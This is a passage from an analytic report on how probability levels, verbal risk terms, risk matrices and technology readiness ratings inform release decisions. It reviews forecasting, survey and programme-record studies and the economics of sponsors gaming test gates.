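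The 299 failure-free trials require no assumption about the tail, only that the trials are independent and represent real use. The choice between the two kinds of test therefore depends partly on how well engineers understand the failures. If a known physical process governs landing speed, and earlier vehicles have shown what its extremes look like, 50 measured landings may be convincing. If landings fail for reasons unrelated to that process, such as a software fault that shuts off the engine, engineers can learn little about the danger from the speeds of successful landings. Testers who record both the speeds and the failures can at least check whether failures occur about as often as the fitted curve predicts.

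## Experiments and surveys on how people use levels and numbers

Real readers often misunderstand a rating or ignore some of the information in it, although the theory so far assumes an official who does neither. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the Cuban exiles had about a 30 per cent chance of toppling Fidel Castro's government, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant favourable odds.

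### What rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measures how much accuracy forecasts lose when categories replace their numbers. The data came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

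The volunteers gave numerical probabilities, and Friedman and colleagues later rounded each one to the midpoint of a category. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67 per cent became 83.3 per cent. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.60 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

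The table shows the median increase in the Brier score after rounding. Superforecasters are the best-performing 2 per cent of volunteers each year. The last column uses the seven categories that the US Director of National Intelligence recommends, which are narrower at both ends of the scale.

| Forecasters | Two equal categories | Three equal categories | Seven equal categories | Seven official categories |
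|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Untrained, working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained, working in groups | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |

Friedman and colleagues stress that rounding consistently reduced accuracy. With seven categories, though, the loss was only about 1 per cent for the typical question. It was much larger with two or three categories, especially for the best forecasters.

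The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original errors were small. With three categories, a forecast of 0.98 becomes 0.833. If the event happens, the error score rises from 0.0004 to 0.028, about 70 times as high, although a reader would have expected the event with either forecast. At a release gate the change could still be serious, because a 2 per cent risk of failure would become almost 17 per cent.

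The position of the boundaries also mattered. The lowest of seven equal categories covers everything up to 14 per cent, while the lowest category on the official scale covers only 5 per cent or less. The superforecasters' average loss was 40 per cent with the equal categories and 6 per cent with the official ones. An organisation that wants to keep only a few levels can therefore recover much of the lost information by making the levels narrower where its best assessors make fine distinctions.

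Friedman and colleagues also estimated the smallest number of equal categories to which each person's forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged about 11. A statistical model put the number at about three for an otherwise average forecaster who had no training and worked alone. An hour of training in probabilistic reasoning added about 0.7 of a category, and working in a team added about 0.4. The estimates are probably low for people who made few forecasts, because losses are harder to detect in small samples, but they suggest that the right number of levels depends on the assessors' skill.

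The tournament measured the information in forecasts and did not test what anyone would decide after reading them. Its forecasters also had the advantage of quick feedback, which many people who certify complex systems lack. They made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, whereas an engineer who estimates a one-in-a-thousand risk may never find out whether the estimate was right.

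### How readers interpret words

Friedman and colleagues treated each category as equivalent to its midpoint. Readers interpret verbal categories much less consistently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, officially defines its probability terms. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90 per cent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values they could have meant.

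One group saw only the words, while another also saw the official table of meanings and could reopen it at any time. The table below shows the share of each group whose lowest and highest values both fell within the official range.

| Term | Official meaning | Words only | With table of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
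| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This test is strict, because a single value outside the range fails it. But about half of each group gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10 per cent. The volunteers' best estimates also tended towards the middle of the scale. In a risk report, this tendency could lead an official to read a "very unlikely" failure as 20 per cent likely and hold back a system that the assessors consider safe, or to read a "very likely" failure as 70 per cent likely and underrate a serious danger.

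Most volunteers also put some of the terms in the wrong order, and those who saw only the words averaged 1.8 reversals each. The wording of some sentences may have contributed, because Budescu and colleagues tested the negative terms by rewriting several statements as double negatives, such as one about how unlikely it was that heat waves would not become more frequent. Numbered levels have the advantage that nobody is likely to think level 5 is higher than level 6.

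A later survey tested whether printing numbers beside the words helps readers. Budescu and other researchers showed IPCC sentences to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, randomly assigning some to see the terms alone and others to see them with their meanings, as in "very likely (more than 90 per cent)". Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that the numbers raised the share of correct interpretations from 27 to 40 per cent. According to Fordham University, where Budescu worked, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, and the numbers doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms.

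The numbers helped, but 60 per cent of interpretations were still wrong even when readers could see the correct range. Budescu suggested that some people could not set aside their own opinions about climate change when they estimated the intended meaning. Officials with firm opinions about a spacecraft might have the same trouble.

Verma and colleagues also quoted N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author who saw no reason to change the format. He said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had seriously objected. This is weak evidence that they understood, because people who misunderstand a word usually don't realize it. Budescu and colleagues call this an illusion of communication, in which everyone assumes that others interpret the terms as they do.

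The evidence is less clear on how much a single reader varies. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several literature reviews which suggest that each person uses a term fairly consistently but that people differ widely from one another. It also cites studies that dispute that individuals are consistent, since context can change what a word means to them.

Organisations also define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three official scales, in which the word means 60 to 90 per cent (NATO), 66 to 90 per cent (European Food Safety Authority) and 66 to 100 per cent (IPCC). A contractor and a government office using different scales could therefore agree that success is likely while one allows for up to a 40 per cent chance of failure and the other for at most 34 per cent. Readers could misunderstand the verbal risk grades in AI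 developers' reports in a similar way.

### Reading a risk matrix

Readers of a risk matrix have to interpret two sets of categories at once. Cox's theorems concern errors that the grid itself produces. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested whether people can use the information the grid contains. They ran two online experiments with 2,699 people, recruited to match the UK population by age and sex. Each person saw one or two flood risks at a time, with likelihood and impact each divided into five categories.

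The main test had 18 questions about comparing risks, such as which of two risks a local government had made less likely by a greater amount. In the first experiment, people saw a standard matrix (average score 7.6), a matrix with square cells (7.2), a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner (7.8), or a short paragraph of text (7.2). People with the standard matrix answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on average, and did not do significantly better than people who read the text. The matrix with growing cells had a small advantage over text.

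Most participants could read the category of a single risk, and average scores on these basic questions were between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8. Comparisons were harder because each category of likelihood was about five times the one below it, while labels from 1 to 5 look evenly spaced. On such a scale, a reduction from 5 to 4 looks the same size as one from 2 to 1 but is 125 times as large.

In the second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues told all participants that each step meant a fivefold increase. Half of the conditions used the labels 1 to 5, and half used 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The second set of labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. The benefit was still clear when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer just by reading the labels.

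The labels mattered more than the grid. With a separate key and the new labels, people who read plain text averaged 10.9 correct answers, and people who saw the standard matrix averaged 10.3. The best matrix combined the new labels with cells of increasing size and descriptions along the axes. Its users averaged 11.1, which still left almost two in five answers wrong.

However, labels from 1 to 625 on the impact axis imply that a catastrophic flood is 625 times as bad as a limited one, which was true by definition in the experiment. On an ordinal impact scale like the National Risk Register's, the same labels would imply differences in severity that nobody has measured. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers could make an imprecise assessment look more precise than it is.

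The participants were members of the public who spent about 23 minutes on the task and were paid £1.40 or £2.20. An official at a release gate has more time and can ask engineers what a rating is based on, but also has a budget and a schedule to protect. Experience may help, since participants who already knew risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard format, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Scientific training does not prevent all errors. In a survey cited by Sutherland and colleagues, professional ecologists correctly interpreted 93 per cent of graphs with ordinary scales but only 56 per cent of those with logarithmic scales on both axes.

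Users' preferences were a poor guide to which format worked. When asked, 42 per cent preferred the labels from 1 to 5, 35 per cent preferred the new labels and the rest had no preference.

### Colour boundaries

The colours of the cells add a third set of categories. In *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from a Cambridge research centre, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Suppose an organisation can afford only one of two repairs. One reduces a risk from 625 to 125, but the cell stays red. The other reduces a risk from 25 to 5 and turns the cell from yellow to green. The first repair removes 25 times as much risk, but the change of colour makes the second more attractive.

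The evidence is preliminary and comes from two randomised experiments in which people chose between options or said how much they would pay for a reduction in risk. The preference for crossing a boundary appeared only among more numerate people, or was stronger among them. Sutherland and Protopopescu point out that such people are the most likely to use risk matrices, and recommend leaving out colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

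At a real gate, a sponsor may have a better reason to care about the boundary between colours. If a red hazard stops the launch, the sponsor gains more from turning it yellow than from a larger reduction in risk that leaves it red. Removing the colours would not change this, because the cutoff creates the incentive.

Shading can also mislead people. In an earlier experiment, people underestimated the danger from a wildfire when a map used transparency to show levels of risk. Matzen (2025) followed this up in *Transparent Risks Revisited* and found evidence that people take darker areas to be more dangerous.

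### False precision and numeracy

Defenders of categories argue that a number can make an analyst seem to know more than they do. Friedman and colleagues note that the US National Intelligence Council defended its use of words in 2007 by saying that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". They also quote Lowenthal's leading intelligence textbook, in which he questions whether a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance in anything but the analyst's conviction.

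The tournament data are partial evidence against this objection. For forecasts between 15 and 85 per cent, rounding to seven equal categories increased the average error by 1 to 4 per cent, so the finer distinctions contained some information.

The objection is stronger at the ends of the scale. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below 15 per cent or above 85 per cent, the average error rose by 3.4 per cent but the median fell slightly. On a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, rounding these forecasts improved accuracy by 7.5 per cent at the median and 1.1 per cent on average. Many forecasters had apparently been overconfident, and moving a forecast of 1 per cent to 7 per cent corrected this. But rounding made superforecasters' extreme forecasts less accurate, raising their Brier scores by 32 per cent at the median.

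Release gates for dangerous systems depend mostly on extreme probabilities, so an engineer's estimate of 0.001 deserves little trust without test data or a record of similar estimates that proved right. An organisation can deal with overconfidence by rounding the estimate to a category, but adjusting it or reporting an interval around it keeps more of the information.

The tournament can't show how much accuracy rounding would lose at such low probabilities. The finest scale that Friedman and colleagues considered was whole percentages, and the Brier score changes very little with differences between small risks. On average, the error in forecasting 0.01 for an event with a true probability of 0.001 adds as much to the score as the error in forecasting 0.509 for one with a true probability of 0.500. For a launch vehicle, the first error would overstate the risk of losing it tenfold.

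These studies give only limited support to another argument for categories, that they suit people who are less comfortable with numbers. In the matrix experiments, people did slightly better with the familiar labels from 1 to 5 on basic questions, which only required reading off a value, but much worse on comparisons. Among the forecasters, numeracy and education did not predict how many categories a person could use once Friedman and colleagues had accounted for general accuracy.

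### Agreement between assessors

Assessors may assign different levels to the same evidence. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2017 US intelligence report, which concluded that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this conclusion, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence".

These levels don't show how far apart the agencies were. Their opinions may have been almost the same but fallen on either side of a boundary. The levels also don't make clear what the agencies disagreed about, because confidence properly describes the quality of the evidence, but analysts often use it to mean the probability that a claim is true.

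Readiness levels should produce more agreement than this, because they refer to tests that engineers either have or haven't carried out, but their definitions still leave room for judgement. Two competent teams could read the same test report and one could choose level 5 and the other level 6, because they disagree about whether a laboratory chamber reproduced the relevant environment. More precise definitions would probably help, although the volunteers who misread the IPCC's terms could open exact definitions with one click.

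An organisation can measure agreement by having two teams rate the same technologies independently. The share of matching ratings can be misleading if most technologies receive the same level. Suppose each team gives level 6 to 80 per cent of the technologies and level 5 to the rest. Their ratings would match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) even if both teams assigned the levels at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

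kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the teams' ratings match 75 per cent of the time, kappa is only 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Disagreements near the pass mark, such as those between levels 5 and 6 at Milestone B, matter most. Every critical technology has to pass, so even rare disagreements can change the outcome. Suppose one team passes all twelve technologies in a system, and a second team has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each one. The second team then has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least one technology, which would fail the whole programme.

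Continuous scores don't prevent such reversals, but an official who sees estimates of 0.93 and 0.91 on either side of a cutoff knows that the teams almost agree and can ask for more trials before deciding.

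## What programme and test records show

Readiness levels could give useful warning even if assessors sometimes disagree about them, provided that programmes with low ratings usually turn out worse. Researchers have tested this by comparing readiness at the start of a programme with later delay and cost growth. They have found a fairly consistent link with delay and a doubtful one with cost. There is much less evidence on whether systems that pass a readiness gate go on to work in the field.

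### GAO's 23 technologies

GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) compared 19 technologies from five weapon programmes with four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. GAO chose companies known for developing advanced products quickly, and a mix of weapon programmes with and without problems. It asked each technology's managers what readiness level the technology had reached when it was added to the product. Their answers ranged from 2 to 9.

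GAO gave cost and schedule results for four products:

| Product | Levels of its key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter (US Army) | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-armour munition (US Army) | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 88% | 62% |
| HS-702 satellite (Hughes) | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car (Ford) | 8, 8 | None | None |

The two products with immature technology overran badly and the other two did not overrun. With only four products, this could easily be chance. If two were bound to overrun regardless of readiness, there would be a one in six chance that they were the two least ready. Both overruns were also Army programmes and both successes were commercial, so the table doesn't show whether readiness or some other difference between Army and commercial programmes explains the result. Of the two Army programmes, BAT had lower readiness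 ratings than the Comanche but a smaller overrun. GAO acknowledged that changes to the Comanche's scope, funding and pace had also contributed to its growth.

Hindsight is another problem, because the managers rated their technologies after they knew how the work had gone. A manager who has struggled with a sensor for ten years may well remember it as less mature than it seemed at the time.

A comparison of technologies within the Comanche programme is more persuasive, because they all faced the same funding cuts and had the same customer. The engine and rotor started at readiness level 5, caused fewer problems and added little to the overrun. The integrated avionics and the infrared night sensor started at level 3. The contractor struggled to make the avionics modules work together within the size and weight limits, and about ten years after the programme began, neither the avionics nor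 the sensor had passed level 5.

GAO's results also depend on when it started measuring delay. Hughes spent more than ten years on its solar cells before it began developing the satellite, and Ford worked on voice control for a similar time before putting it in a Jaguar. GAO counted neither period as delay because it measured from the start of product development. A strict gate may therefore move some of the waiting to an earlier phase. GAO argued that this is still worthwhile because early work needs only a small team, and it cited an estimate by industry experts that solving a problem before product development costs a tenth as much as solving it afterwards.

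A high readiness level did not guarantee acceptance at Ford, either. The Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system at level 8 because the system missed its cost target.

### Delay in NASA programmes

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, had a larger and more uniform sample of 28 NASA programmes. They measured delay as a share of the original plan:

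delay = (final duration − planned duration) / planned duration

A programme planned for 50 months that takes 60 has a delay of 20 per cent. Dubos and colleagues fitted one curve to the average delay at each readiness level and another to the largest delay. The last column below comes from their formula for the largest delay.

| Level at start | Average delay | Average on fitted curve | Largest delay on fitted curve |
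|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% |

On the fitted curve, the average delay falls by about 43 per cent with each additional level. In the raw averages, nearly all of the improvement between levels 5 and 7 occurs between levels 5 and 6, and level 7 is only one percentage point better than level 6. This fits a pass mark of 6 better than GAO's preference for 7, but there are only about six programmes at each level, so one or two unusual programmes could have produced the pattern.

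The curve for average delay has an R² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This measures how closely the curve follows five averages, and Dubos and colleagues urged caution about it because the sample was small. An official at a gate has to judge a single programme, and delays varied widely between programmes. At every level, including 4 and 5, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. A gate at level 6 would have held back the on-time programmes at levels 4 and 5 along with those that ran very late.

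Dubos and colleagues took the standard deviation of delay at each readiness level to be a quarter of the range between the smallest and largest delay. On that assumption, and with equal numbers of programmes at each level, a rough estimate is that readiness accounts for a little under half of the variation in delay between programmes. However, a quarter is too small for groups of six, because the range of six normally distributed values averages only about 2.5 standard deviations. With that correction, the share falls to about 25 per cent. If one programme at level 5 and one at level 6 were picked at random, the level 5 programme would have the smaller delay between 26 and 34 per cent of the time, depending on which standard deviation is right.

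Dubos and colleagues advised managers that a programme starting at level 6 should add 43 per cent to its schedule to keep the risk of a further overrun to 20 per cent. With the corrected, larger standard deviation, it should add about 51 per cent.

The study gave each programme the average of its components' readiness levels, weighted by component cost and rounded down, so that 4.62 became 4. It therefore did not test the kind of rule the Pentagon uses, in which the least ready critical technology decides the result. There is the usual objection to averaging levels, and weighting by cost also means that a cheap part counts for little, even if the whole spacecraft has to wait for it. Dubos and colleagues had considered using the lowest level but wanted to reflect each component's cost. In 2011 the journal that published the final version of their paper also published a response by Conrow,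 *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, which examined their claims about schedule risk, probability distributions and modelling.

The quality of the original ratings limits any study of this kind. In 2011 NASA's Earth Science Division noticed that instrument teams were applying the readiness level definitions inconsistently, which made it hard to compare proposed missions. *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions*, by Leete, Romero and colleagues, describes the agency's 2013 attempt to fix this. Fourteen instrument teams rated their own technology in a standard workbook, and engineers from three NASA centres reviewed the results, which ranged from level 4 to level 7.

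The reviewers still found odd ratings. One team had given simple, commonplace flight software the lowest readiness level of anything in its instrument because nobody had started writing it. The workbook's questions were hard to follow consistently, and some reviewers started solving design problems instead of checking maturity. Leete and colleagues recommended that reviewers report directly to the official who requested the assessment, because otherwise the developers could ignore them.

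Because the teams were competing, NASA did not publish the ratings by mission, so outsiders can't compare them with what happened later. Leete and colleagues concluded from experience that large problems mostly arise when a flight project depends on technology still in development, but that a high readiness level does not guarantee success. For example, a supplier can close or a key engineer can leave.

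Random rating errors make readiness look less useful than it is, because some immature programmes end up among the mature ones. Errors made in hindsight, as may have happened in GAO's study, make readiness look more useful than it is.

### Cost and delay in Pentagon programmes

Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, examined weapon programmes during full engineering development. They considered technology maturity, based on readiness levels, and design maturity, the share of engineering drawings ready for release to the manufacturer. Programmes that met GAO's standard for design maturity had less cost growth and less delay. Meeting its standard for technology maturity was linked to less delay but not to lower cost growth. Another dissertation, *Application of System Maturity Level to Cost and Schedule Risk*,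 notes that earlier research found no statistically significant link between a system's overall technology maturity and its cost growth.

This counts against the argument that early maturity saves money. It also contrasts with preliminary results from some of the same researchers. In *Empirical Assessment Of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi (2012) started with 128 programmes from GAO's reports. They removed ships and programmes with less than three years of data or too few measurements, which left 54. They then chose 32 at random, eight from each service and eight joint programmes. Like Dubos and colleagues, they grouped programmes by maturity and fitted a declining curve. For the period up to the design review, R² was 0.99 for both delay and growth in unit cost. By the start of low-rate production, it was 0.93 for delay and 0.84 for cost.

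The later study found no link with cost, although the first analysis had an R² of 0.99. The two analyses covered different periods and measured maturity differently, so the second does not strictly refute the first. But it suggests that a near-perfect fit to grouped data from 32 programmes is weak evidence.

Katz's dissertation, which has the same title as the 2015 paper, reports a lack of evidence that following the Pentagon's own maturity guidance, as distinct from GAO's, affected cost or schedule. The Pentagon's pass mark at Milestone B may be too low, at level 6 compared with GAO's level 7. Or most programmes may have met the Pentagon's standard, leaving too few failures for a comparison.

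Many programmes enter development below GAO's standard. Kamp and Malalla (2019), in *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, assembled 151 yearly observations of 48 major programmes from reports published between 2007 and 2017. All fell between Milestone B and when the first units could use the system. About 54 per cent of the programmes achieved technology maturity by GAO's definition, 41 per cent design maturity and 7 per cent production maturity. Those without technology maturity were not necessarily breaking the Pentagon's rule, since a technology at level 6 satisfies it.

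### Operational tests after the gate

The people who receive the equipment care more about whether it works than about the delay and cost that matter to the programme office. Kamp and Malalla have limited data on this because they included a programme in a given year only if both GAO and the Pentagon's operational test office had reported on it. They sorted the problems in the test reports into eleven kinds and looked for a statistical link between each kind and maturity.

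| Kind of problem in tests | Link with maturity |
|---|---|
| Software | Yes |
| Command, control and communications | Yes |
| Integration of the system's own parts | Yes |
| Size, weight or power | Yes |
| Payloads, such as sensors and weapons | Yes, with estimated readiness level only |
| Reliability, maintenance and availability | None reported |
| Working with other systems | None reported |
| Ease and safety of use | None reported |
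| Control of the vehicle or weapon | None reported |
| Propulsion and energy | None reported |
| Structure | None reported |

The lower half of the table includes much of what a mission-based assessment is meant to find out. A vehicle built only from proven technologies can still break down too often or be too awkward for a tired crew to operate. If the pattern is real, an official who sees only readiness levels learns little about these faults.

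The link Kamp and Malalla found may not be real. They began with more than 30 possible predictors and removed them until only significant ones remained, which tends to exaggerate the links that survive. With only 48 programmes, this procedure can also discard real links. Even a real link would not show that immature technology caused the problem. A more mature system usually undergoes tougher tests, which can reveal more faults.

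The estimated readiness levels can't show whether gates work, either. The Pentagon seldom publishes actual levels, so Kamp and Malalla inferred them from the tests and milestones that each system had completed. They counted a system that had passed Milestone B as level 6 and one that had passed Milestone C as level 8, which assumes that each system had reached the level required at the gate it passed.

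The Marine Corps' Advanced Amphibious Assault Vehicle, a troop carrier designed to skim across the sea at high speed, shows how programme records and test results can differ. In 1999 GAO cited it as one of two Pentagon programmes that had followed an approach like the commercial one and had so far avoided problems with key technologies. It was then within 15 per cent of its cost and schedule estimates. Its prototypes later proved unreliable in operational testing, and the Pentagon cancelled the vehicle in 2011, in large part because of its cost. Judging a gate by a programme's first few years can therefore be misleading, though one case can't show how often this happens.

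### Readiness and good management

All of these studies observed programmes whose managers decided how to run them. A capable manager may mature the technology early and also write a realistic schedule, hire good engineers and resist late changes. Readiness would then predict on-time completion even if the rating itself had no effect.

In the more successful cases GAO described, research organisations kept control of a technology until it had reached at least level 6, and product managers could refuse it if it fell short. Managers could also change the requirement, as the Navy did when it accepted an existing weapon-ejection system for the Virginia-class submarine after a new one failed to mature as expected. The Comanche's managers had no such freedom, because the helicopter's fixed performance requirements demanded the advanced sensors and avionics. These cases raise the serious possibility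 that a rule requiring level 7, but leaving the requirements and the budget calendar unchanged, could produce higher ratings without the results that accompanied them at Ford.

Bailey and colleagues (2014), cited by Kamp and Malalla, found that the engineering work underlying a readiness assessment predicted quality and programme performance, while the assessment itself did not. The assessment could still be useful, because the prospect of one may prompt the engineering work. But the finding suggests that an organisation gains little by adding a rating to a programme that is not going to do that work. GAO acknowledged in its 2020 guide that some agencies had played down readiness assessments or questioned their value.

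Excluding cancelled programmes creates a different bias. Kamp and Malalla removed them, and Dubos and colleagues needed a final duration, which a cancelled programme does not have. If immature technology makes cancellation more likely, the worst immature programmes are missing from the data, and the studies would understate the danger of starting early. But politicians also cancel programmes with sound technology when these are too expensive or no longer needed, so the bias need not always run in that direction.

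Measuring delay against the original plan has a weakness too, because a programme can avoid delay either by working quickly or by planning for a long development. Dubos and colleagues were surprised that some programmes at levels 4 and 5 finished on time, and suspected that the programmes' managers had built generous allowances into the schedule.

Low readiness probably does predict delay. The link appears in NASA and Pentagon data, and also among the parts of a single programme, the Comanche. The evidence that a readiness gate reduces delay is much weaker, because testing this would require comparing similar programmes with and without the gate.

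### Comparing the two gates directly

No published study appears to have tried both a readiness gate and a continuous score on the same programmes. The research on readiness levels can therefore show that levels contain some information, but not whether they are better or worse than scores.

For a fair comparison, one team would rate the technologies in each programme, and a second team, without seeing those ratings, would estimate the probability that the system will succeed in its mission. At Milestone B the second team would have to forecast from models and component tests, while at Milestone C it could also use prototype trials. The researchers would set both cutoffs in advance so that each gate passed the same share of programmes. Otherwise the stricter gate would pass fewer bad systems just by passing fewer systems overall.

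They would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a good outcome. Obvious choices are performance in a later operational test, cost, and delay. They would count delay from the start of technology development, so that neither gate looks better just because it moved the wait to an earlier phase. They would keep cancelled programmes in the data and record why each was cancelled.

Researchers can tell which gate is better only from programmes that one gate passes and the other stops, and there may be few of these. Suppose the gates disagreed on ten of the 48 programmes in Kamp and Malalla's data. One gate would have to be right on at least nine of the ten for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the better gate is right in 70 per cent of disagreements, researchers would need about 47 disagreements to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting its advantage.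 At the same rate of disagreement, they would need about 226 programmes, more than the 128 from which Katz and colleagues drew their sample.

The records also cannot show how a stopped programme would have turned out. Pentagon officials can let a programme proceed despite a poor readiness assessment, and those exceptions provide some evidence, but officials presumably grant them to programmes they consider urgent or promising. The cleanest solution would be to decide borderline cases by lot. A defence department is unlikely to do that with a submarine, but it would be easier with small technology projects, such as those that NASA's Earth Science Technology Office funds. These typically start between readiness levels 2 and 4, run for two or three years and undergo a review every six months.

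## Field data on gaming

The studies of programme records mostly treated wrong ratings as honest mistakes. But a sponsor whose funding depends on a gate has a reason to influence the result, and economists have studied how the form of the gate affects the sponsor's behaviour.

### What incentive theory predicts

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models an agent who works for an employer over a period of time and adjusts their effort as results come in. Under their assumptions, the best pay rule is linear, so each extra unit of output earns the same amount. A bonus for reaching a cutoff does worse because the agent eases off once the bonus is safe or out of reach.

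The model doesn't cover cheating, but similar reasoning applies. Suppose three contractors have systems with true success rates of 0.80, 0.89 and 0.95, and each can inflate its reported rate by 0.02. Under one gate, a contractor earns 100 for a reported rate of at least 0.90 and nothing below that. Under another, it earns 10 for every 0.01 of reported rate.

| True success rate | Gain from inflating, reward at a cutoff | Gain from inflating, steady reward |
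|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.89 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 |

If inflating the result costs a contractor 50, counting the effort and the risk of exposure, one contractor cheats at the cutoff and none cheat for the steady reward. If it costs 10, one contractor still cheats at the cutoff, but all three cheat for the steady reward. A cutoff concentrates manipulation in a few cases, while a steady reward gives every contractor a small incentive to cheat, which is enough only when the cost of cheating is low.

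Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) concerns reports that nobody can check. In a standard example, an engineer knows the quality of a system, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An official wants to fund the system at a level equal to its quality, and the engineer wants 0.1 more. If the official believed exact reports, an engineer with a system at 0.5 would report 0.6. The official would expect this, and so could not take exact reports at face value.

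Coarse reports can still be credible. With a bias of 0.1, the engineer can credibly convey only whether the quality is above or below 0.3. The official responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An engineer whose system is exactly at 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Engineers below 0.3 therefore prefer the low response and engineers above it prefer the high one, so nobody gains by lying. A bias of 0.05 allows three levels, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the engineer can't credibly convey anything.

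A score with two decimal places may therefore carry no more information than two or three levels if it comes from the judgement of someone with a stake in the answer. The problem can be worse at a release gate, because the official chooses only between go and no-go. A sponsor who wants a release regardless of quality will say whatever produces one, so the official learns nothing. These results apply to opinions, such as an engineer's unsupported estimate of a failure probability, and not to test data that the official can verify.

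### Tests that sponsors can falsify

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) looked for the best test for an official who wants to approve only systems that meet a true standard, when sponsors can secretly falsify the test's inputs at a cost. The best test sets its pass mark above the true standard and also gives substandard systems some chance of approval. Sponsors of good systems then falsify their results to reach the higher mark, a practice Perez-Richet and Skreta call productive falsification.

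A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both features help. Suppose the true standard is a success rate of 0.90. The sponsor gains 1 from approval and loses 0.05 for each 0.01 of exaggeration, so no sponsor will exaggerate by more than 0.20. With a pass mark of 0.90, every system with a true success rate of at least 0.70 passes. With a pass mark of 1.00, the highest possible, systems with true rates down to 0.80 still pass.

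The official can do better by approving honestly reported substandard systems just often enough that their sponsors gain nothing by cheating. The sponsor of a system at 0.86 would have to spend 0.70 to exaggerate its score by 0.14, and would come out 0.30 ahead. If an honest report of 0.86 has a 30 per cent chance of approval, the sponsor has no reason to falsify it. If the official applies the same rule to every substandard system, and scores are spread evenly, systems between 0.80 and 0.90 pass 25 per cent of the time on average instead of always. The good systems all pass, although the sponsor of one at 0.92 has to spend 0.40 on exaggeration to do so.

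The stricter pass mark resembles a safety margin, but its size depends on how hard it is to cheat, whereas the margins discussed earlier depended on measurement error. A launch authority would find it hard to defend approval by lottery. A limited release for sponsors who admit a shortfall might work similarly, since it also rewards honest reporting.

An earlier version, Perez and Skreta's *Test Design Under Falsification*, found a different optimal test, with a single failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades. Good systems always pass this test, but bad ones may pass too. The test relies on falsification devaluing the grades it produces, and it gives the official at least half the value of full information. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) also finds that rules based on a score are optimal in several leading settings with manipulable evidence. Theory therefore favours levels for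 reports that nobody can check, but it does not favour them in general once sponsors can cheat.

The best arrangement also depends on how sponsors respond. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) compares giving several tests at once with giving them one after another, and finds that either can be better, depending on whether the person tested manipulates the results or invests in real improvement.

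### Retesting

A sponsor can also game a gate by repeating an honestly run test and reporting only the success. A system one standard error below the pass mark passes a single test 16 per cent of the time, but it passes at least one of five tests 58 per cent of the time (1 − 0.84⁵).

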